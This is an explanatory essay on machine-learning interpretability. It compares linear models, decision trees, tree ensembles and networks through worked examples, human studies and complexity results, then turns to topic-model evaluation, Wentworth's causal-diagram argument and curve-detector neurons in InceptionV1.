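The tree comes from the usual greedy method, which tries every yes-or-no question about a single input, predicts the average on each side, and keeps the question that leaves the least squared error. Predicting the overall average of 50 every day leaves an error of 7,200. A question about the weekend lowers this to 7,150, one about temperature to 5,950, and one about rain to 2,200, so rain comes first. The method then repeats the search on each side. On dry days the best question is whether the temperature is above 15°, and on rainy days it is whether it's a weekend. That gives four boxes:

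- dry and above 15°: 95 bicycles
- dry and 15° or below: 55
- rainy weekday: 35
- rainy weekend: 15

The tree has a squared error of 200 and the linear model has 900. In these data, weekends add 10 hires on dry days and remove 20 on rainy days. The linear model has only one weight for weekends, so it uses the average of the two effects, −5. Someone could correctly infer from that weight that weekends hardly affect the model's predictions, but would be wrong to infer that they hardly affect the shop's hires.

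### Two ways of being readable

According to Räz, people understand a linear model through the form of its function. Each weight has a direct meaning, the contributions add up, and the slope is the same everywhere. If raising the temperature by one degree increases the prediction by 2.5 on one hypothetical day, it does the same on every other day. Räz points out that only linear functions allow this inference from local to global behaviour.

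In the tree, the effect of one extra degree varies. On a dry day, going from 12° to 13° changes nothing and going from 15° to 16° adds 40 bicycles, while on a rainy day temperature has no effect. People understand a tree from the top down, first learning how it divides all possible days into boxes, then the value in each box. This is easy when the boxes have short descriptions, such as "rainy weekend". A tree's boxes have such descriptions because a few questions lead to each one, but most ways of cutting a space into rectangles don't produce them.

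Räz also looks for a mathematical property shared by linear models and decision trees that would explain why both are readable, and finds none. Small trees need not be linear, smooth, continuous or even monotone (always rising or always falling). The only functions that both families contain are constants, such as "50 bicycles every day". A tree can keep growing until it fits any finite data set perfectly, so only small trees are readable, whereas a linear model keeps the same form whatever the data.

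None of these reasons depends on how long people have used the methods, but people still have to learn to read the models. Räz requires that people be able to teach, acquire and check this kind of grasp, and a constant slope helps only those who have learned what a slope is. His analysis explains why these models are easy to learn to read.

*Generalised additive models* keep part of the linear form. They replace each weighted input with a curve:

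f(x) = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For the bicycle shop, the curve for temperature might rise until 25° and then fall, because few people cycle in a heatwave. The usual fitting method adjusts each curve in turn while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the curves stop changing. The slope is no longer constant, but the effects still add up, so a person can plot and read each curve separately. These models still can't represent weekends helping business on dry days and hurting it on rainy ones.

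Another method that Räz discusses, multivariate adaptive regression splines, can do this. It builds a function from hinges, which are zero up to some point and rise in a straight line after it, and it can multiply hinges for different inputs. A term such as −30 × rain × weekend would capture the shop's weekend pattern. People can plot the joint effect of two inputs as a surface, but three are already too many for that. (A hinge is the same function that the network units described earlier apply to their totals.)

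Räz identifies four factors in such cases that affect interpretability: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how far each input's effect departs from a straight line, and how inputs interact. Deep networks do badly on all four. He doesn't combine the factors into one score because they trade off against each other. A small tree can be readable even when many inputs interact, since the interactions are only sequences of yes-or-no answers.

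Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compared 16 methods that practitioners count as interpretable on 216 data sets. They saw no objective way to compare interpretability across different kinds of model, so they used stand-ins such as tree size. The most accurate methods for predicting quantities were the explainable boosting machine, which is a modern additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. No method was consistently ahead for yes-or-no predictions.

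### Where readability fails

Lipton objected to the usual ranking partly because linear models can have very many inputs, use engineered inputs, and have weights that depend on which other inputs are included. Räz accepts the first objection as a general rule, since models become harder to read as inputs are added. A small tree or a linear model with mostly zero weights can still be readable when there are many inputs, because readers can ignore the ones it doesn't use.

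Engineered inputs can make a model harder to understand. If the bicycle shop replaced temperature and rain with a "riding comfort score" bought from a weather company, its model would have fewer inputs, but its owner would understand less of it.

Correlated inputs make weights hard to interpret even in tiny models. Suppose the shop has two thermometers that nearly always agree. A model with weights of 2.5 and 0 on the two readings makes almost the same predictions as one with weights of 12.5 and −10, but in the second model a higher reading on the second thermometer seems to drive customers away. Small accidental differences between the thermometers can determine which model training produces. Statistics courses warn about this, so people who know linear regression well have a real advantage, though much of it is knowing when not to trust a weight.

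Small changes in the data can also alter what a model appears to mean. If a festival had raised hires on the warm rainy weekend day from 20 to 45, the greedy method would split rainy days by temperature instead of by weekend, and the weekend would disappear from the tree. In the linear model, the weekend's weight would change from −5 to +1.25.

Räz agrees that such fragility is a real problem but sets it aside, because he thinks it is a problem of understanding the world *with* a model rather than understanding the model itself. The function with the weights 12.5 and −10 is as clear as any other linear function. That seems fair if the question is what function a model computes, but it doesn't explain why training produced those weights, which most people who read a linear model also want to know.

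Tree ensembles are perhaps the most useful case for separating the effects of familiarity and size on interpretability. A random forest trains hundreds of trees, each on a different random sample of the data, and combines their votes or averages their predictions. Boosting also trains many trees, but each one corrects the errors of those before it. Data scientists often use both methods and could read any single small tree in them. Yet Bassan, Amir and colleagues note in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) that practitioners often treat tree ensembles as black boxes.

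Combining many trees makes the model hard to interpret. Two trees with four boxes each can divide the inputs into as many as 16 regions, because each box of one tree can overlap with each box of the other. With 300 such trees and enough inputs, the upper limit is 4³⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁸⁰. Most of these combinations are contradictory and never occur, but far too many remain for anyone to list. The individual trees are as familiar and readable as before, so neither their unfamiliarity nor their form can explain the loss of interpretability.

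### A network rewritten as a tree

A neural network whose units use piecewise linear functions, such as the hinge, can be converted into a decision tree that gives exactly the same answer for every input. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass proposed one exact conversion in 2020. With the hinge, each hidden unit tests whether its total is above zero. If it is, the unit passes the total on; otherwise, it passes on zero. Once the results of all the tests are known, only weighted sums of weighted sums remain, and these collapse into a single linear formula.

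The small network that Slack and colleagues printed shows how this works. Its inputs are a and b, and its first layer gives three questions:

1. Is −2.42a + 0.84 above zero?
2. Is −0.21a + 0.05b − 0.58 above zero?
3. Is 1.32a + 0.06b + 0.31 above zero?

For a = −85 and b = −17, the answers are yes, yes and no. The questions for the second layer depend on these answers. One unit there computes −1.02 times the first unit's activation, minus 0.89 times the second's, plus 0.81 times the third's, plus 4.09. On this branch, the third activation is zero and the first two equal their units' totals, so we can substitute the formulas above, and the next question becomes whether 2.655a − 0.045b + 3.749 is above zero. It is about −221, so the answer is no. The answers for the other two units are also no, and this branch ends in a leaf where the output unit's total is −4.78 for every input that reaches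 it.

On another branch, the same second-layer unit becomes a question with different weights. Six units give a tree with up to 2⁶ = 64 leaves, and each additional unit can double that number. The tree for a network with 300 hidden units, tiny by current standards, could have 2³⁰⁰ leaves, or about 10⁹⁰. Some combinations of answers are impossible (three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven regions rather than eight), but the number of leaves is still enormous for networks of ordinary size.

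A decision tree can therefore be as opaque as a network. Converting a network into a tree doesn't make it interpretable, because the conversion preserves almost nothing that made the bicycle tree readable. Each question mixes all the inputs instead of testing one, each leaf can contain a linear formula, and the tree is far too large to read in full. The conversion may even hide structure, since a unit that does one job in the network reappears in thousands of branches with different weights. Knowing how decision trees work doesn't help a reader understand such a tree. The path for a single input is still fairly short, though, with one question per hidden unit.

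### Can people predict what these models do?

Experiments with people test more directly whether linear models and decision trees deserve their reputation for being interpretable. In the study by Slack and colleagues, 930 of the 1,000 participants passed an attention check and said they had made a full attempt. Each of them worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, first on a given input and then on a slightly altered one. The data sets had two to five inputs, and a random guess had a 50% chance of being right on each task.

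| Model | Right on the first input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Participants took longer on all the models when there were more operations, and some needed over 30 minutes for a network. But their accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations only for trees. Slack and colleagues saw no clear trend for the other two models, possibly because the operation counts varied less or because some participants hadn't understood the task.

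If Räz's analysis is right, the logistic regression result is surprising. Only one input changed, so anyone who knew about constant slopes could have multiplied the change by that input's weight and added the result to the old total. Yet 38% of participants got the answer wrong. Perhaps the form of a linear model helps mainly people who have learned to use it, but we can't confirm this from the study because it did not compare participants with different training.

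*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi et al., 2021) used a more realistic linear model with many more inputs. The model classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake from the words in them and was right 87.8% of the time, compared with about 60% for people. The study split 173 participants into groups of about 25, and each participant spent 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. Participants first guessed what the model would predict for a review. Then they edited the review to make the model less confident, and watched its prediction change as they typed. During training, one group also saw highlights that showed the weights of the words.

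Participants who weren't shown the weights guessed the model's prediction correctly 53.1% of the time, and those who were shown them 54.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, and both groups did barely better than chance. The highlights appeared only after each guess, so the experiment tested what people had learned about the model rather than whether they could calculate with it. Even after seeing the exact weights of a linear model on many reviews, people could not reliably predict what it would do.

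They did somewhat better at changing its output. While the highlights were visible, participants lowered the model's confidence by an average of 21.3 percentage points, compared with 8.0 points in the group without highlights. On the test reviews, where nobody saw highlights, the reductions were 8.9 and 5.9 points. Arora and colleagues describe this smaller gap as statistically significant, but the interval in their regression table runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points, which includes zero. People may learn a few useful associations between words and predictions without being able to add them all up.

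The same experiment included BERT, a large neural network for text. Two popular methods for explaining individual predictions did not help people lower BERT's confidence on the test reviews, but a linear model trained to imitate BERT did. Participants who saw the linear model's weights and its 20 strongest words for each class reversed 31.6% of BERT's predictions at test, compared with 12.4% in the group without explanations. However, they were no better at guessing BERT's predictions. A readable approximation can therefore give people some control over a network without helping them predict its output.

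Being able to simulate a model also doesn't guarantee that a person will notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to work with models that estimated property prices. According to Arora and colleagues, participants in that study could simulate a linear model with two inputs but not one with eight, and could not correct the mistakes of any of the models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, and suspected that information overload was the cause.

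All these participants were members of the public. Kaur and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), studied professionals instead. They observed 11 data scientists using two interpretability tools, one of them based on generalised additive models, and surveyed 197 more. Many relied on the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' plots showed. This looks like familiarity that brings comfort without knowledge. However, none of these experiments gave the same task to beginners and to people with long experience of the method, which is the comparison needed to test the familiarity hypothesis.

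### Questions that a computer can answer quickly

We can compare models without relying on anyone's experience by how much computation it takes to explain their decisions. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, linear classifiers and neural networks this way, for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

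Take a bank that approves a loan if this score is at least zero:

score = 3 × job + 2 × savings + 2 × guarantor − 4 × missed payment − 2

An applicant with a job, savings, a guarantor and no missed payments scores 5 and gets the loan.

To find the fewest of her answers that would have to change to reverse a linear model's decision, it is enough to rank the inputs by how much changing each one would lower the score, then change them in that order until the decision reverses. A missed payment lowers her score from 5 to 1, and losing her job as well lowers it to −2, so two answers would have to change.

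A sufficient reason is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are. We can find it using the same ranking. If she has a job and has never missed a payment, the score is at least 1 even without savings or a guarantor. Neither fact is enough on its own.

Of the eight possible combinations of answers from applicants with a job, five lead to approval. Ranking doesn't help find this share, and the number of combinations doubles with every added input. Nobody knows a fast method that gives the exact number of approved combinations for every linear model.

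For a decision tree, a computer can easily calculate the share of applicants approved by adding up the known fractions covered by the approving leaves. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision is harder. The path to a leaf is always a sufficient reason, but not always the smallest. For example, suppose a tree splits first on savings, then on employment in both branches, and approves exactly the applicants who have a job. Every path includes both features, but employment alone determines the decision. In a large tree, finding the smallest reason can require searching through an exponential number of subsets.

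In Barceló and colleagues' results, "fast" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no method is that fast unless a standard assumption of complexity theory, such as P ≠ NP, is false.

| Question about one decision | Trees | Linear models | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse it | fast | fast | hard |
| Is this set of facts sufficient? | fast | fast | hard |
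| Smallest sufficient set | hard | fast | harder still |
| Exact share of inputs with a given answer | fast | hard | hard |

Networks are never easier than trees or linear models, which agrees with the common ranking. Trees and linear models each do better on one question, so neither is simply more interpretable than the other. For linear models, the count can also be computed quickly if all weights are small whole numbers, and a good approximation can always be computed quickly. Neither is true of networks. Barceló and colleagues showed, under a further unproven assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, that finding the fewest changes is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

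Bassan and colleagues later proved that many of these questions become hard for an ensemble of just two linear models that vote together. Suppose one model votes yes if a weighted sum is at least 100, the other votes yes if the same sum is at most 100, and the ensemble answers yes only if both do. Finding an input that gets a yes means finding weights that add up to exactly 100, which is the subset-sum problem, known to be hard. Small ensembles of trees remain manageable because a computer can go through every combination of their leaves, but the questions become hard with hundreds of trees, even if each tree is tiny.

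*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) moves from single decisions to questions about a whole model, such as whether an input ever matters. Suppose a linear model answers yes if 12a + 20b + 34c + d is at least 33, where each input is 0 or 1. The input d changes the answer only if the other terms add up to exactly 32, which happens when a and b are 1 and c is 0. If we raise the threshold to 45, the other terms would have to add up to 44, which they never do, so d never matters even though its weight is still 1. This question is computationally hard for linear models in general, but a computer can answer it quickly for trees by comparing the leaves in pairs.

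Räz considered linear models whose output is a quantity, and for these one can always infer global behaviour from local behaviour. When a threshold turns the score into a yes or no, this inference is limited, and knowing every weight no longer makes it easy to say which inputs can affect the answer.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) reports an even more mixed result for additive models. If each input has only a few possible values, finding the smallest sufficient reason is fast, because the computer can try every value and find the highest and lowest points of each input's curve. If inputs vary continuously, it is still fast for smooth curves made of simple polynomials, but hard if each curve is the output of its own neural network or ensemble of trees. Additivity therefore helps only to the extent that the separate curves are easy to analyse.

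These differences would exist even if nobody had heard of decision trees or linear models, so they are evidence that mathematical form matters independently of familiarity, though only for the questions that researchers chose to study. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they note that their analysis concerns the worst case, which may be rare in practice.

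The theory also doesn't account for what the inputs mean, so its results for the bank's model would be the same if job and savings were renamed x₁ and x₂. And a fast calculation may not produce anything a person can use. If each input to the 100,000-word spam filter records whether a word is present, a computer can find the smallest sufficient reason almost instantly, but that reason might be a list of 400 words.

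## Topic models and causal diagrams

The inputs of the bank's loan model had names such as "job" and "savings" because people had chosen and measured them. Training also creates parts that nobody has named. Topic models are a good test of whether such parts mean anything, because their mathematics is fully specified, yet people still have to work out what each learned topic is about.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

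A topic model finds recurring themes in a large collection of documents. K-means would put every newspaper article in exactly one cluster, which poorly suits an article about a senator who buys a football club. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) proposed a model, known as LDA, in which each document can mix several topics. LDA became the most influential topic model.

In LDA, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The model assumes a story about how documents arise:

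1. Pick the document's mixture of topics at random, for example 75% topic 1 and 25% topic 2.
2. For each position in the document, pick a topic at random according to that mixture.
3. Pick a word at random according to that topic's probabilities.

Nobody writes like this, and the story ignores word order, but it gives every possible document an exact probability. ("Latent" means hidden, since readers see only the words. The Dirichlet distribution is the formula for the random choice of mixture.)

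Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and there are two topics:

| | team | win | vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Topic 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With the mixture above, the probability of "vote" at any position is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2. In general,

p(word) = Σ p(word | topic) × p(topic | document)

where the sum is over the topics.

Learning works backwards from the words. Take an article that reads "team team team win vote", and let s be the share of topic 1 in its mixture. Each "team" then has probability 0.1 + 0.4s, "vote" has probability 0.5 − 0.4s, and "win" has probability 0.4 whatever the mixture. The five words together have probability

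(0.1 + 0.4s)³ × 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.4s)

which is highest at s = 7/8. If all mixtures were equally likely beforehand, this is the most probable one. A single "vote" is enough to make some of topic 2 more likely than none.

In practice the topics are unknown as well, so the algorithm has to find them and the mixtures together. Gibbs sampling, a common procedure, starts by assigning every word in every document to a random topic. It then goes through the words one at a time and draws a new topic for each, favouring topics that are already common in that document and that account for the same word elsewhere. Words that often occur in the same documents gradually collect in the same topics. An exact calculation would have to sum over every possible assignment of words to topics. For 1,000 words and two topics there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible assignments, so practical methods only approximate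 the answer.

Anyone who has taken a course in probability can follow all of this without knowing what a topic stands for. Blei and colleagues explained in a footnote that they called the variables "topics" to draw on intuitions about text, and that they made "no epistemological claims" about them beyond their use in representing probabilities of words. Biologists independently invented the same model to study ancestry. In their version, the topics are ancestral populations and each person's genes are a mixture of them.

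### Finding the intruder

An LDA model with 50 topics and a vocabulary of 8,269 words has over 400,000 probabilities. People usually read only the few most probable words in each topic and guess its theme. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues used two tasks in the first experiments on whether topics make sense to people, reported in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009).

In *word intrusion*, a participant sees six words in random order and tries to find the intruder. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The intruder is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so people can't spot it just because it is rare. Most people pick apple from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but they can only guess when shown car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire. A topic's score is the share of participants who find the intruder.

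*Topic intrusion* tests the mixtures. The participant reads a document's title and first few sentences, sees four topics, each shown as eight words, and tries to pick the one that doesn't belong. Three are the topics to which the model assigns the largest shares of the document. The fourth, the intruder, is drawn at random from the topics with low shares. A correct answer scores 0. A wrong answer scores the logarithm of the ratio of the intruder's share to the chosen topic's share. If the intruder has a share of 1% and the participant picks a topic with 20%, the score is ln(0.01/0.20), or about −3.

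Chang and colleagues fitted three models, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The models were LDA, an older model that fits each training document's mixture separately, and the correlated topic model, a refinement of LDA that can represent which topics tend to occur together. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Eight workers did each set of ten tasks, for 7 to 15 cents. The researchers removed proper nouns from the texts because early trials had required too much encyclopaedic knowledge.

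They also tested how well each model predicted the words in documents it hadn't been trained on. The correlated topic model usually did best. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, it ranked the words that actually occurred 852nd on average out of 15,273, compared with 930th for LDA. But the correlated model scored worst on both of the tasks given to people. Overall, models that predicted words better tended to have topics that made less sense to the participants.

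Chang and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the model finds closely related topics, so the intruding word can come from a topic similar to the one being tested. People might fail to spot a word about Congress among words about elections even though both topics are meaningful. This explanation works less well for topic intrusion, where the intruder is a topic with only a small share in the document.

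Some topics were odd. The top words in one LDA topic were committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis, and seven out of eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic. Perhaps the newspaper had printed enough articles about taxi regulation for this grouping to improve the predictions. Training favours topics that make the observed words probable, and a topic can do that without having a theme that people recognise.

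### Automatic coherence scores

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers wanted a formula that would predict the results. Lau, Newman and Baldwin reported in 2014 that some formulas correlated with human judgements, and one called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) became the standard. For two words a and b,

NPMI = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

where p(a) is the share of short stretches of text, often ten words long, that contain a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both words. If each word occurs in 1% of the stretches and both occur together in 0.1%, they meet ten times as often as they would by chance, and their NPMI is 1/3. Unrelated words score 0, and words that occur only together score 1. A topic's coherence score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

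*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined forty papers that introduced neural topic models. All forty claimed better coherence, but none had tested it systematically with people. The researchers then trained LDA and two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles and had at least fifteen people judge each topic. They calculated that the 2009 experiment had used too few workers per task, eight, to compare models reliably, so its ranking of the models is less certain.

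One of the neural models clearly scored best on NPMI. People were better at finding intruders in its topics than in LDA's, but they rated LDA's topics higher, and the differences were small. Even with the best formula, about one in five of the significant differences between sets of topics did not appear in the human scores.

The formulas gave high scores to obscure topics. One had the top words "inc", "6mo", "earns", "otc" and "rev", which often occur together in company reports. Its NPMI was high, but participants rated it 1.6 out of 3 on average. Participants were familiar with the words about 70% of the time for the winning neural model and over 90% of the time for the other two models.

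People also missed topics that had a clear meaning. Only 23% found the intruder in an LDA topic that included bedroom, bath, taxes, market and broker. These words are typical of the newspaper's property listings, so a regular reader might have recognised the topic without knowing how LDA works.

More recent tests are closer to what researchers do with topics. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) showed people fifteen keywords and seven documents from a topic. Participants named the topic, then rated and ranked seven more documents by how well they fitted that name. If a topic is meaningful, the documents in which it has a large share should fit the name best. LDA, then over twenty years old, did at least as well as two newer models. NPMI was unrelated to the human results. Low agreement between people usually meant that a topic was too broad or contained several themes.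 The test also exposed a weakness in LDA, which sometimes assigned a document entirely to one topic merely because no other suited it better.

*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) compared six topic models on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals, with ten philosophy students as judges. Some of the models group documents by numerical representations from neural networks. One of these, Top2Vec, had the highest automatic coherence but the lowest word intrusion score, 69%. Another, BERTopic, had the second-lowest coherence but the highest word intrusion score, 90%.

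In a new task, the students saw eight words and had to decide whether they came from one topic or two. Top2Vec did best, so its topics may be easy to tell apart even though their words don't fit together well. The margins of error were wide. The intruders were also not equally difficult for every model, but correcting for that difference didn't change the ranking.

BERTopic came last in *ProxAnn*, where people mainly judged documents, and first in word intrusion, where they saw only words. These results are compatible because the tasks and collections differed. A topic can have a clear list of top words and still be a poor guide to which documents are about its theme.

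Language models now help judge topics. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) asks a language model to rate a topic's words from 1 to 3 and list any that don't belong. In *ProxAnn*, the better language models agreed with the human judges about as well as another person would. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) builds topics from a language model's internal features instead of words and still uses the intruder test, though topics made of words were sometimes more coherent.

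### A sprinkler without its name

People who interpret topics know that they are guessing. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that a causal diagram can look better understood than it is because its parts already have names. His example comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causation. The season affects how often it rains and how often a sprinkler runs, rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. Each of these five things is a node in the diagram. Arrows show which nodes directly affect which, and the model stores the probability of each node's values given the values of the nodes that directly affect it.

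Suppose that in spring it rains on 40% of days, the sprinkler independently runs on 10%, and the pavement gets wet whenever either happens. The pavement is wet on 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 46% of spring days. On a wet day, the chance that it rained is 0.40/0.46, or about 87%. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance of rain falls back to 40%, because the sprinkler alone would have made the pavement wet. A sensible person would reason the same way, so the model seems easy to interpret.

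Wentworth's argument has five steps:

1. The diagram seems interpretable because its results agree with what we know about rain and sprinklers.
2. The calculations never use the names. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.
3. We could therefore replace every name with a random string without changing the model's content, although it would then look much less interpretable.
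4. To interpret a model is to find out what its internal quantities correspond to in the world.
5. Without the names, we would have to work out what each node stands for, just as we would for a neuron that seems to respond to trees. We are no better at doing this for diagrams than for networks.

Wentworth concludes that neural networks are no less interpretable than these other models. Naming a node doesn't make it interpretable, because somebody still has to check that a node called "tree" reliably tracks trees. He even sees an advantage in unnamed neurons, since they make it obvious that we don't know what they represent.

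The third step is weaker for nodes whose values were measured. If the numbers for "rain" came from a rain gauge, the name records their source. The calculations don't need this information, but a person needs it to connect the model to the world, and according to the fourth step, interpretation consists of making that connection. The third step works much better for hidden nodes, which nobody has measured. LDA's topics are hidden nodes, and the intruder tests check whether people can give them a meaning. People often can, partly because each topic comes with a list of familiar words.

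The fourth step is also narrower than what many people mean by interpretability. Even if the nodes were named with random strings, we would know that every stored number is the probability of one node's value given certain others. We could also see that once we know the values of the rain and sprinkler nodes, the season makes no further difference to whether the pavement is wet. Researchers would consider it major progress to discover that a neural network was doing this kind of reasoning over an enormous unlabelled diagram, and a causal diagram provides that knowledge from the start. Each weight in a network also has an exact role, which is to multiply an activation, but it need not be a probability.

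### Replies about size, training and engineering

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agrees with much of the post but thinks its title is too strong. If a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret. But if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, people will probably understand neither. He suggests a milder title saying that logical and probabilistic systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

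This seems right, and it makes size the main difference between the models. According to another reply to the post, M can be much smaller than N when people already understand the process well enough to restrict the model, as in a physics experiment, or when the data is so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn. In the first case, much of the understanding comes from people's prior knowledge. The number of parameters also isn't all that matters, since the 50-topic LDA model has over 400,000 of them but only 50 topics to name.

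Another objection is that training the parts together may change what they represent. An engineer could take the season from a calendar and the sprinkler's state from a sensor on its valve, and test each separately. Suppose instead that training adjusts the whole system at once to predict slippery pavements. If the sensor sometimes fails, training might make the "sprinkler" node depend partly on temperature, because people water their gardens on hot days. The predictions would improve, but the node would no longer record whether the sprinkler ran.

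This difference is real, but it doesn't depend on whether the model is a diagram or a network. People can decide in advance what each part of a network should detect and train the parts separately. They can also train a probabilistic model with hidden nodes as a whole, as they do with LDA. Training the parts separately may reduce performance, since training everything together is a powerful method. Building a model by hand also doesn't guarantee that the names of its parts stay accurate. In ordinary software, a variable called "distance_km" may hold miles after somebody replaces a sensor, and many common bugs are like this.

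Some very large systems seem to be well understood. Examples from the debate are the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Perhaps no one person understands all of such a program, but its builders know what each part is for because they decided what it would do before writing it. So size alone doesn't prevent understanding, at least when a team can divide the work.

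These programs are weaker evidence against Wentworth, because people wrote them and he is mostly concerned with models that learn their structure from data. A better counterexample would be a program derived from data by a computer that people could read as easily as their own code. Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, have come close with small models of handwritten characters by choosing building blocks that already made sense to people. It is unclear whether this would work for a much larger model. A model that covered everything people write about might have to be complicated in any notation.

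## An image network and its curve detectors

An LDA topic comes with a list of words that people can read. A hidden unit in a neural network comes only with weights, so somebody has to find out what it responds to. Chris Olah and his team at OpenAI did this for parts of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Szegedy and colleagues published in 2015. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying the network as biologists study cells, one neuron and one connection at a time. (Researchers in this field usually call units neurons.)

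InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs. The labels are names of objects, including about a hundred breeds of dog, and none is for curves. Yet ten neurons in an early layer respond to curves, and these became the team's main test of whether people can fully understand a learned feature.

### Sliding a filter over an image

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that each neuron applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. This filter detects vertical edges:

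```
−1   0   1
−1   0   1
−1   0   1
```

Suppose it slides over a small patch of an image that is dark on the left and bright on the right, where each number is the brightness of one pixel:

```
2   2   2   9   9   9
2   2   2   9   9   9
2   2   2   9   9   9
```

At each position, the network multiplies each of the nine pixels under the filter by the corresponding weight and adds the results. At the far left, all nine pixels are 2, so the total is −6 + 6 = 0. One step to the right, the filter's left column lies on 2s and its right column on 9s, which gives −6 + 27 = 21. The next position also gives 21 and the last gives 0, so the high values are at the edge.

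A horizontal edge gives zero everywhere, because the left and right columns of the filter cancel. If the patch were bright on the left instead, the totals at the edge would be −21, and the network would replace them with zero. Detecting that edge takes a second filter with the signs reversed. The edge filters in the first layers of image networks nearly always come in such pairs.

The grid of outputs from one filter is called a feature map. Each filter in the second layer takes as input a small block from all the first layer's feature maps, so it can combine a vertical edge in one place with a horizontal edge in another. Convolution also makes the network easier to study, because a filter does the same thing at every position.

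The first layer of InceptionV1 consists mostly of edge and colour-contrast filters, much like the patches that k-means found. We can view these weights as small pictures because each one applies to a pixel. In later layers, each weight applies to another neuron's activation, so we can't interpret a picture of the weights without knowing what those neurons respond to.

### Finding out what a neuron responds to

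The simplest method is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate a neuron most. This can mislead, because when things occur together in photographs, it is hard to tell which of them activates the neuron. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the curve neurons show clocks, so someone who saw only these might call it a clock detector.

A second method, described in *Feature Visualization* (2017), synthesises an image. It starts from random noise, calculates how the neuron's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, and then adjusts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation most. The calculus is the same as in gradient descent, but the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

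Brightening a pixel by 1 changes the output of the edge filter above by that pixel's weight. So we can raise the output by starting with a grey square in which all nine pixels are 5 and adding the filter's weights to it at each step. After four steps, the left column is 1, the middle column is still 5 and the right column is 9. The output has risen from 0 to 24, and the square now shows a vertical edge.

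In a deep network, this procedure on its own mostly produces noise that activates the neuron strongly but has no recognisable content. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at every step to favour patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes. They can also restrict the search with a statistical model of real photographs. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which details come from the neuron and which from the model of photographs.

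One synthesised picture may also show only part of what a neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron whose picture showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the procedure generated several pictures and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, only the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this. One showed a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

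The third method is to read the weights between neurons that already have names. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron with positive weights from window detectors at the top of its filter and from wheel detectors at the bottom. Readers can see that this arrangement detects cars because the input neurons have names; without them, the weights would be grids of numbers.

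### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The ten curve neurons are in a layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examined these neurons with every method they had, and studied neuron 379 most closely.

Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, drawn equally from each range of activation, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. He used four labels: a curve in the right orientation, an imperfect curve, a curve more than 45 degrees off, and no curve. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and the images that activated the neuron strongly were reliably curves.

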